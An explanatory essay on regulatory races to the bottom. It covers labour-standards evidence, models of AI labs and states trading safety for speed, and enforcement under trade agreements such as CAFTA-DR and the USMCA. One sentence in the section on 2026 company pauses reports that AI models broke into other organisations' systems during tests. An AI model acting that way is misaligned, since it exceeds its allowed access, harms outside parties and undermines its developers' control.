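### Do governments undercut one another?

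A race to the bottom occurs only if companies move toward weaker standards and governments respond by weakening their own. Olney points out that most earlier studies examined only the companies.

Olney examined both in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1985 to 2007. He used an index of employment protection that runs from 0 to 6, where higher scores mean it is harder to dismiss workers or hire temporary ones. The average score fell from 2.45 to 2.04 over the period. He measured investment by the sales of American companies' foreign subsidiaries. He compared each country with itself over time and allowed for taxes, wages, skills and other influences.

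When a country relaxed its labour rules, American subsidiaries there sold more. The effect was largest for goods shipped back to the United States, which a company could make almost anywhere, and smallest for goods sold locally. This pattern fits companies responding to the rules better than it fits a general boom in the host country. Olney also found that governments relaxed their own rules after competing countries did. To separate this response from a shared trend toward flexible labour markets, he used the part of each competitor's change that he could predict from its ruling party and union membership.

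But people disagree about whether employment protection is good, and Olney leaves open whether less of it is a bad outcome. Also, while Germany and Spain relaxed their rules, France and New Zealand tightened theirs.

Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, studied how labour standards in 148 developing countries responded to standards elsewhere from 1985 to 2002. Their index covers 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as the right to form a union or strike, and higher scores mean better protection. They compared each country's score with the average score of the others, weighted towards larger economies. If all other countries' scores fell by one point, a country's own score would fall by 0.41 points. A typical fall elsewhere, of 2.4 points, would lower it by 3.8 per cent of the average score.

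Davies and Vadlamannati found the effect mainly in enforcement and, with the same weights, found no significant response in the laws themselves. The effect was also much stronger among countries whose standards were already weak, where a typical fall in other countries' standards lowered the overall score by 5.1 per cent. In countries with stronger standards, only enforcement responded, by 0.8 per cent. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries and reaches similar conclusions.

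These estimates depend heavily on how the model handles events that affect every country at once. Researchers often remove such events by adding a separate constant for each year. When Davies and Vadlamannati did this, the sign reversed, and a one-point fall elsewhere appeared to raise a country's own score by almost six points. They argue convincingly that this is an artefact. Each country's "elsewhere" average leaves out the country itself, so each year the countries with the best scores automatically have the worst averages elsewhere. They used a steady time trend instead. But a trend does not remove a sudden worldwide decline, which could then look like competition. Their best defence is that strong-standard and weak-standard countries had similar trends but responded very differently to changes elsewhere.

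Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi are more sceptical. They argue that the earlier studies did not separate the influence of competitors' worsening labour practices from that of improving ones, since a country that follows its competitors in either direction produces a positive correlation. They therefore kept only the cases in which competitors' practices had got worse. They also identified competitors more carefully, by how similar their exports were and how much they sold. An earlier study had sorted exports into ten broad categories, one of which includes both wood products and steel.

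The analysis used one dataset on 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and another on 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. In both, the estimated effect of competitors' practices was close to zero and not statistically significant. The analysis also found no evidence of a "regulatory chill", in which competition stops standards from rising without making them fall.

This is the strongest evidence against a general race driven by exports. It does not refute Olney, because a government may ignore a foreign competitor's exports and still weaken its rules to attract a factory. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi recommend the same precautions for future work on investment. Until someone does that work, competition for investment seems the more plausible cause of a race, though its size in poor countries remains uncertain.

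All these measures also leave out much of what people mean by labour standards. Janz and Messerschmidt warn against treating union rights as a stand-in for working conditions, since investment may affect the two differently. None of the three studies would detect a country that stopped requiring machine guards but left union rights unchanged.

Davies and Vadlamannati report that earlier studies of environmental rules tended to find governments responding to one another in a way consistent with a race to the bottom. Many of those studies compared American states or rich countries, so they are weak evidence about competition between rich and poor countries.

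### The California effect

Trade can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Californians buy so many cars that manufacturers elsewhere adapted to the state's rules, and many found it cheaper to build all their cars the same way. By the 1980s, about half of Germany's car exports to the United States went to California. German carmakers had already paid to meet its limits and did not want to compete at home with cars that fell short, so they joined environmentalists in lobbying for strict rules in Germany and the rest of the European Community.

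Vogel tied the effect to three conditions: the importing market must be large, it must have a political movement strong enough to demand high standards, and the rule should concern the product itself. An inspector can test a car's exhaust but cannot tell from a shirt whether the person who made it was allowed to join a union. Labour standards govern how a product is made, so they fail the third condition.

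Greenhill and colleagues asked whether trade could spread labour rights anyway. Companies such as Nike had come under pressure from activists and consumers over conditions at their suppliers, and had begun to demand improvements. Greenhill and colleagues compared labour rights in each of 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 with those in the countries that bought its exports. Countries that sold to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves. A country's trading partners mattered more than how much it traded.

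The effect on actual practices was weaker, as one would expect if governments passed laws to satisfy foreign buyers and then did not enforce them. Davies and Vadlamannati found the opposite imbalance, with countries competing downward mostly in enforcement. The two findings are consistent, but they are not independent because both studies rely on the same index. Davies and Vadlamannati also found that countries that had ratified the ILO's main conventions on union rights tended to have better laws and worse practices.

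### When each direction prevails

*Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, by Im and McLaren, presents a theoretical model in which opening to trade makes countries richer, and richer countries choose stricter labour standards than they would have chosen in isolation. But in the model, standards can still fall somewhat when more competitors join the world economy. A country's standards could therefore have fallen recently and still be higher than before it began to trade. A comparison of open and closed economies would miss the recent fall.

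Olney's results suggest that downward pressure on standards is most likely when a company can make the same product in many places and sell it far away. It is also more likely when a government can save employers money by sending fewer inspectors, without changing the law. Countries that already have weak standards seem to respond most to one another, perhaps because they compete for the same factories.

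Trade pushes standards up only if a large buyer cares about them and can check that they are met. Checking is easiest when the standard affects the product itself, but certification can sometimes let buyers check how a product was made. Greenhill and colleagues cite earlier work on ISO 14001, a standard for how companies manage their environmental effects, which found that companies in exporting countries adopted it more often when it was common in the countries they sold to. Buyers could ask for the certificate, so no government had to test anything at the border.

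The effect on standards also depends on who buys the exports. In the period that Greenhill and colleagues studied, developed countries with relatively strong labour rights bought a large share of developing countries' exports. If importers with weak standards bought most of those exports instead, the same mechanism could lower standards.

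## Whether AI safety rules face the same downward pressure

Competition could weaken AI safety rules in two ways. A developer could move, or threaten to move, to a country with laxer rules to save money, which could start the kind of race to the bottom that people fear from social dumping. A developer could also cut safety work to build a powerful system before its rivals do, even if it stayed where it was and saved no money. Governments can behave the same way when they fear that another state will get ahead.

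An import duty can offset what a shirt factory saves by not installing machine guards, at least in the country that charges the duty, but it cannot offset the advantage of having the most capable AI model first.

### Moving to laxer countries

A factory can escape a labour law by moving, because the law applies where people work, but many AI rules apply where people use the system. A developer in Texas that sells a hiring tool in France has to meet European rules on hiring tools, and would still have to if it moved to Singapore. Rules on training are easier to escape. If a country limits how much computing power a developer may use, the developer can rent a data centre abroad and deliver the finished model over the internet.

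In an article for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the choices governments and companies make about regulation as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and if they evade, the government either enforces the rules more strictly, perhaps against conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Finally, a company may leave the market, as Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. A country can therefore end up with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

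Between countries, companies can exploit differences in the rules, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. They can also play governments against one another. Lancieri and colleagues think this could lead to any of four outcomes:

- Many countries keep their own rules and accept some evasion. This works if complying with several sets of rules is cheap.
- Governments harmonise their rules because the differences have become too costly. Competition authorities did this for mergers, since one country's veto could block a worldwide deal.
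- One large market sets the standard for everyone, which is called the Brussels effect when the market is the European Union. Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.
- Each country insists on its own regime whatever the cost, and companies build separate products or abandon some markets.

The Brussels effect, which is closely related to Vogel's California effect, may be weaker for AI than for chargers or cars. Apple would have had to make two kinds of phone to keep its own charger outside Europe, whereas a developer can withhold a feature from one region quite cheaply. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Rules about training should spread further, because few developers would train a second frontier model for one market. But training rules are process standards,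 which importing countries find hard to check.

Lancieri and colleagues expect the fourth outcome, with some cooperation among allies, because governments see AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, likewise expects clubs of countries with similar interests. Separate national regimes would not necessarily be lax; China's controls on data and foreign models, for example, are strict. Lancieri and colleagues worry most about harmonisation at a low level, which could happen if companies persuade many governments to leave them alone.

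There is little evidence of companies moving to countries with weaker AI safety rules. In January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded several AI safety measures through Executive Order 14179. Lancieri and colleagues suggest the order may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States, but they name no company that has done so. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* also describes only a risk, that companies could operate from permissive countries and reach strict ones through intermediaries.

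Threats and fears of departure are easier to find than actual departures, and they can weaken a rule even if nobody leaves. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said that the company might leave the EU if its rules were too strict. In 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress warned California's governor in a letter that SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic harms from AI, could damage the state's "innovation economy". According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, he vetoed the bill under immense pressure. The letter shows that opponents thought this argument would persuade him, but not that any developer would have left. A law that covered every model sold in California would have given developers little reason to leave.

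### Cutting safety to be first

A separate line of models, starting with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), covers the second pressure. In that paper's model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

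A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, teams differ little in capability, so cutting corners on safety can easily decide the race.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting another team win, is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Teams have no reason to cut further, or to cut less, when the gain equals the cost:

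s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams, but only to 60 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up, which means taking almost no precautions when the two are close. At μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises to about 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

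No team in this model saves money by being careless. The model also differs from trade competition in who gets hurt. A country that keeps requiring machine guards loses orders, but its own workers stay safe, whereas a team that takes every precaution can still suffer a disaster caused by a careless rival.

### More firms, more speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety only slows a team down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In this model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

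In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains why, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing to build AGI even though each expects it to do the firm more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. The argument assumes that leaving the race gives no protection from such a catastrophe. It could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

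Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A tax on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in such a market.

### How much of the race is about the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why labs go too fast. A lab that speeds up adds to a danger that all labs share, but it considers only its own share of that danger. It also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, although its gain is the other labs' loss.

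The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research into more capable models. Suppose that one more month of delay reduces the accumulated risk of catastrophe by V. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would accept the delay whenever

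V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting the profits a month later. A lab in a race accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the common rule accepts a month's delay for a risk reduction of 0.25 per cent. A racing lab requires 8.3 per cent, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5.

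In Gan's main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6 per cent. The rule cuts capability research from 50 per cent of computing power to 0.06 per cent. If governments tolerate no more than a year's delay, the best common rule still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets κ so that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. This method attributes to the contest whatever speed the other motives don't explain. The contest accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent,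 racing is still riskier, but the contest's share of the difference falls to 44 per cent.

One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it adopts the same drastic limit, its rivals reduce research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can credibly commit to caution, because they expect its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize compared with what a lab keeps if it loses. If the prize is relatively small, they speed up.

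Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. In the model, if such audits made every lab raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the labs would also raise capability research to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would then fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. Faster racing could thus cancel part of the benefit of an agreement on safety alone. However, labs in this model earn nothing from serving customers while they race, so they give up less than real labs would by moving computing power into research.

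### When rivals can see and respond

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and can see what the other does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and capabilities can advance faster. When the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

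The choice depends on how this risk compares with the profits from going faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm at full speed raises its own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. Suppose also that safety advances at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 5 per cent and they avoid the danger. When racing carries a constant risk of disaster below 5 per cent a year, both firms prefer to race, and no promise to hold back will last.

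Between 5 and 10 per cent, the firms can settle into either both racing or both holding back. Both would be better off holding back, but each would race if it expected the other to race no matter what. Above 10 per cent, it is no longer stable for both to race, because the leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never slows down. The safety is worth more than the 10 percentage points of profit growth it gives up.

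This gives more reason for hope than the earlier models do, but it depends on each firm being able to see and respond to the other's moves. If firms can hide new models until they deploy them, one can build up a lead before the other reacts. In the middle range, restraint then lasts only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability made matters worse, but the teams in their model chose only once, so they could use the information to decide how much safety to sacrifice but not to reward a rival's restraint.

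Voluntary restraint also depends on the starting point. Fudenberg and Koh's main results start from two equal firms whose capabilities are just within what safety research can handle. If safety is already far behind, the leader keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing too much. Someone who thinks frontier AI has already outrun safety research should therefore expect less restraint than these results suggest.

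### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states trying to build superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival.

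In this example, two equally capable states are in a race where the loser gets nothing, and C is 4. With technological uncertainty set fairly low, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time. The table shows the resulting payoffs, with state A's first.

| | State B: pause | State B: race |
|---|---|---|
| State A: pause | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| State A: race | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

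Each state does best by matching the other's choice. Pausing while the other races doesn't help, because the reckless rival will probably win and the pause lowers the overall risk only from 15 to about 12 per cent. Each state therefore needs to trust the other to pause. With these settings, the table's pattern holds for any C between about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is lower, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in the tariff game, and if C is higher, pausing is always better.

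The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk and no penalty for the delay. A moratorium that might last for decades, or never lead to a safe system, would be much less attractive. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as one player, so a government that worries more about the next election than about C could still choose to race.

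They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, citing surveys, open letters and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. But their American examples include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the next administration reversed much of that policy, so public concern can rise without making a government more willing to pause.

### The argument for deregulating first

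The models assume that less caution gives a useful lead. Abiri (2025) challenges that assumption in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that states must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. As examples, he cites Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

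Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows developers, and the lead provides more security than the lost oversight would have. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. On the third, he argues that deregulation would give adversaries tools for disinformation and make biological weapons easier to build.

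His third argument is the strongest, because it holds even if a lead does last. The first is weaker, because a country can lose a lead within a year and still gain a great deal from it if AI starts to speed up AI research. In Gan's scenario, racing labs cover the second half of the distance in about three months. Much of the research Abiri cites for the second argument concerns environmental regulation. AI developers may well benefit from clear rules on liability, but they would lose six months to a rule that held back a model for that long.

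If Abiri is right, governments are racing partly because they wrongly believe a rival will gain a lasting lead, and better evidence could slow them down without a treaty. But a government that holds this belief has the same reason to cut safety whether or not the belief is true.

### What governments and companies have done

Governments have adopted both weaker and stronger AI rules since 2025. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in 2025. Supporters said the country would lose to China without the ban, but Congress did not enact it.

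In a clearer case of delay, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This fits the idea that governments relax rules to keep companies, but lobbying, American pressure or slow preparation could each have produced the same delay. Showing that competition caused it would require evidence that European governments acted because other countries had weaker rules. The same law banned AI-generated intimate imagery, which a government that only wanted looser rules would not have done. High-risk duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so we can learn little from the delay about the race to build frontier models.

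American states have moved towards more AI regulation. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* counts over 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, of which about 11 per cent became law. Many of the bills dealt with matters such as synthetic media and consumer protection, so the total is weak evidence about frontier safety. New York's RAISE Act is more relevant because it applies to frontier developers. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

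New York's decision shows that competition between states does not always prevent new rules. It doesn't show that there is no downward pressure, because the law might have been stricter without that competition. A state also risks little by regulating models that its residents use, since a developer cannot escape such a law by moving its offices. A limit on training inside New York would be a harder test, because developers could avoid it by training elsewhere.

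The change that best fits the racing models came from a company, Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A company worried only about costs would have no reason to mention its lead. But the condition shows only how Anthropic justified the change, and a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could also point to its rivals. No one can know whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge when a pause became expensive.

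OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. These pauses are evidence against the simplest racing models, in which a firm never slows down while its rivals continue.

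The pauses are weaker evidence that firms will slow down to protect everyone else. Both companies' models had recently broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so each company had its own reputation and legal position to protect. The pauses were also short and close together, which limited how far either company could fall behind the other. A long pause by one company while its rivals kept going would be much better evidence of restraint. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of several rival companies supported him. Firms trapped in a race would want an industry-wide slowdown, but critics suspect that established companies also want rules that protect their profits.

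## Labour and environmental clauses as minimum standards

Governments that worry about a race to the bottom can promise one another not to lower their standards. Many trade agreements now contain such promises about labour and environmental law alongside tariff commitments, a combination that Shaffer calls a package treaty. A government that mainly wants to export may accept labour rules as part of a package even if it would refuse them on their own.

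### Three promises

The least demanding labour clauses require a country only to enforce the labour law it already has. Each country still writes its own law, which avoids the objection that foreigners imposed it. But a country with a weak law commits to very little, and it can repeal the law without breaching the agreement.

A promise not to weaken the law to attract trade or investment closes that gap. In the first version of the shirt example, Northland and Southland both start with a rule on machine guards and want to keep it, so this promise alone would stop the race. However, it does not require a country that never had the rule to adopt it.

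Labour chapters usually take their international minimum standards from a declaration that ILO members adopted in 1998, which covers union rights, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. Both American and European agreements incorporate it, according to IELP Blog's *The Panel Report Under the EU-Korea Trade Agreement Concerning Labor Practices* (2021). Environmental chapters often name treaties instead, such as the one on trade in endangered species. Poor countries have the most reason to resist a minimum because they may have more urgent uses for the money it would cost them, as Southland does in the second version of the shirt example.

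### From NAFTA to Guatemala

The United States, Mexico and Canada signed a labour agreement alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and both took effect in 1994. Each country promised to enforce its own labour law. Someone who thought Mexico had failed to do so could complain to a labour office in one of the other two countries, which could investigate and ask for talks between ministers. Only complaints about child labour, minimum wages or workplace safety could go on to arbitration and a fine. Complaints about union rights could go no further than talks. No complaint reached arbitration in the agreement's 26 years.

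The main text of CAFTA-DR, an agreement between the United States, the Dominican Republic and five Central American countries, provides that a member "shall not fail to effectively enforce its labor laws", and members can take disputes over this obligation to arbitration. But a failure breaches the treaty only if it is part of "a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and occurs "in a manner affecting trade".

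In 2008 unions complained to the US government about Guatemala. Paiement's *Leveraging Trade Agreements for Labor Law Enforcement* (2018) notes that the dispute that followed was the first labour complaint to go through arbitration under a free trade agreement. The dispute took nine years. The two governments signed a plan for better enforcement in 2013, but the United States returned to arbitration after Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of it, according to *Wrong Turn for Workers’ Rights* by the labour rights group ILRF.

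The United States and Guatemala disagreed about what it means to affect trade. Guatemala said that prices or trade flows had to change. The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel rejected this, because an employer who saves money by breaking the law may keep the savings as profit. Even if prices fell, a foreign government could hardly separate the effect of weak enforcement from the effects of exchange rates or material costs. The panel also rejected the American view that any effect on an exporter's labour costs was enough.

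In the panel's reading, a failure to enforce affects trade if it gives some competitive advantage to an employer that trades with other members. The United States therefore had to show that each employer either exported to a member country in a competitive market or competed with imports from one. It also had to show what effects the failure had, and that they were enough to give the employer an advantage.

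The panel found that Guatemala had failed to secure compliance with court orders at eight workplaces, affecting 74 workers. At Avandia, a clothing manufacturer, workers tried to start collective bargaining in November 2006, and the company dismissed all nine leaders of the union they were forming. Eight days later, a court ordered Avandia to take them back. After nine months, only two had returned, in worse jobs. The panel had no record of Avandia's costs, but it inferred that the company had gained an advantage because it no longer faced much risk that its workers would organise.

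The evidence on other employers was weaker. Another clothing company, Fribo, took back 15 workers about three months after a court order, and the United States did not show that the delay had hurt their ability to organise. It also could not prove that Solesa, a rubber producer, exported to other members, because its evidence was one worker's statement and trade figures for Guatemala's whole rubber industry.

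The United States had proved that one failure, at Avandia, affected trade, but a single failure is not a recurring course of action or inaction. The panel was willing to assume that all eight failures together formed such a course, but it had no evidence that together they affected trade. Guatemala won because the treaty required the same failures to meet both conditions.

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) said the panel had "incorrectly concluded" that there was no effect on trade, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR faults panel for 'incorrectly' concluding Guatemala labor violations did not affect*. In ILRF's *Labor Experts Censure “Wrong Turn” in CAFTA Arbitration Decision*, three labour experts objected that two of the three panel members were trade lawyers with no experience of labour matters. Their criticism has some merit, because workers who see colleagues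 fired for organising are likely to be intimidated whether or not their employer exports anything. But the panel did not demand proof of changed prices, and was willing to infer an advantage from the facts of a dismissal. The United States seems to have lost partly because it argued that it did not need evidence about each workplace and so offered little.

The treaty's wording also mattered. The panel noted in a footnote that the NAFTA labour agreement used a different phrase, "trade-related". CAFTA-DR's drafters could also have chosen a broader phrase.

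### Korea and the international minimum

The European Union's agreement with South Korea commits both sides to "respecting, promoting and realising" the basic ILO rights and to making "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the ILO's main conventions. If 90 days of consultation fail, either side can take a complaint to a panel of experts, as IISD's *The “‘trade-related” conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel* (2021) explains. The EU asked for a panel in July 2019, objecting to parts of Korea's union law and complaining that Korea had not done enough to ratify four conventions.

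Korea replied that the EU had shown no connection with trade. In January 2021 the panel decided that the EU did not need to show one. The two sides had promised to respect rights in line with their obligations as ILO members, and those obligations protect workers whether or not they produce for export. According to *Enforceable Social Clauses in Trade Agreements with ‘Bite’?*, the panel could also judge Korean law in some detail because it relied on standards that the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association had already interpreted.

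The panel found against Korea on its union law and recommended changes to the rules on who could join or lead a union. Steptoe's *The EU-Korea FTA Labor Dispute* reports that the panel accepted that Korea had kept up its efforts towards ratification.

The EU could not impose a penalty under this agreement, and European unions called for sanctions in ETUC's *Korea trade breach shows need for EU sanctions over labour violations*. *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* nevertheless credits the case with getting Korea to ratify three conventions and amend its union law. But Korea's parliament amended the law at the end of 2020, before the panel reported, and the government said the panel had not taken this into account, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Expert Panel*. The ruling therefore came too late to cause the amendment, though the threat of losing may have contributed to it.

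### One factory at a time

When the United States, Mexico and Canada replaced NAFTA with the USMCA in 2020, they added a much faster procedure, the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism. Democrats in the US Congress had insisted on it. Bown and Claussen (2024), in *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement*, cite estimates from that period which put Mexican wages at about a fifth of American wages in car assembly and about an eighth in car parts. Part of the gap reflected weak bargaining rights rather than lower productivity. Mexico also negotiated under pressure, because President Trump was threatening to leave NAFTA and Mexico would have lost more than the United States if he had.

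The mechanism lets the US government act against a single workplace. In October 2025, unions and a lawyers' network petitioned it about a ThyssenKrupp plant in San Luis Potosí, alleging that the company had dismissed workers for trying to organise an independent union. A US committee has 30 days to decide whether a petition contains sufficient, credible evidence. The committee found that this one did, so USTR asked Mexico for a review.

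Mexico has 10 days to agree to a review and 45 days from the request to complete it, according to USTR's *United States Seeks Mexico’s Review of Alleged Denial of Workers’ Rights* (2026), which concerns a later case. At the ThyssenKrupp plant, Mexican officials trained staff on their rights and monitored the site. The company reinstated two workers with back pay, agreed on rules for union access and issued a neutrality statement. The case closed in March 2026, about five months after the petition, according to La Razón's *Mecanismo laboral del T-MEC falla a favor en SLP* (2026).

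Companies come under pressure before anyone has found a violation. When USTR requests a review, it usually also tells the Treasury to suspend the final customs accounting for the factory's goods. The goods can still enter the country, but importers don't know how much they will owe. If the dispute continues, the United States can withdraw the factory's tariff benefits and refuse entry to repeat offenders' goods, according to USTR's *Chapter 31 Annex A; Facility-Specific Rapid-Response Labor Mechanism*.

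The mechanism applies only to workplaces that produce goods or services traded between the member countries, but complainants do not have to prove a competitive advantage. American officials do not have to prove bad faith either, as Mondaq's *Could Your Mexican Operation Become The Next USMCA Case?* warns employers. In ordinary labour disputes between governments, the USMCA reverses the burden of proof from the Guatemala case, so a panel presumes that a failure affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise.

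In the first three years, US officials investigated only ten facilities. Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) reports 51 cases by late October 2026, including 14 that year. Few cases have reached a panel. USTR lists two panel requests, while Vanguardia counts five panels. In one early case, a factory paid more than $600,000 in back pay to at least 154 dismissed workers, according to USTR (2024).

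The mechanism's speed is hard on employers. In November 2026 the United States requested a review of MadoBox, which makes boxes for avocado exporters. The company said it had laid off workers because exports had fallen, not because they belonged to a union. The Rio Times' *Mexican Box Maker Blames Layoffs on Avocados* (2026) reports that avocado exports had dropped sharply, but the customs measure began before Mexico had examined the explanation. Opportimes' *Industrial policy in the USMCA includes the MLRR* reports that Mexico's carmakers' association considers the mechanism effective but wants Mexico to be able to bring cases against factories in the United States and Canada.

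The mechanism will last only as long as the USMCA. At the first joint review, on 1 July 2026, the United States refused to extend the agreement for another 16 years. It will expire in 2036 unless its members extend it, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026). The three countries will now review it every year, and any of them can leave on six months' notice. National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026) lists stronger labour enforcement among the possible subjects of further talks.

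### Cambodia's bonus

A 1999 agreement between the United States and Cambodia used a reward instead of a penalty. The United States offered to raise its quotas on Cambodian clothing imports by up to 14 per cent a year if working conditions in the industry substantially complied with Cambodian law and international labour standards. ILO inspectors visited the factories and reported on them.

Because the bonus depended on compliance across the whole industry, each factory had a reason to want its competitors to comply, but was also tempted to leave the expense to them. Cambodia's government partly addressed this problem by requiring factories to accept inspections if they wanted to export under the quotas.

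The bonus disappeared at the start of 2005, when the worldwide system of clothing quotas ended. The inspections continued, partly because foreign brands wanted the information. The United States could offer the bonus only because it already restricted imports of Cambodian clothing.

### Effects on workers and forests

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how much working conditions have changed. Bown and Claussen called for research on how the Rapid Response mechanism affects workers at the factories it targets and at others.

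Studies of other clauses have had mixed results. Abman, Lundberg, McLaren and Ruta, in *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* (2023), combined household surveys from about 100 developing countries with data on which trade agreements banned child labour. Agreements without a ban reduced child employment and increased school enrolment, especially at ages 14 to 17. Bans had the opposite effect, increasing child employment and reducing enrolment.

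A ban could increase child labour if employers respond by paying children less but still hire them. A family that depends on a child's earnings might then send the child to work for longer, or send a second child. Governments may also be more likely to demand bans where they expect child labour to become a problem. The study used methods meant to separate this possibility from the effect of the ban, but it is hard to rule out completely.

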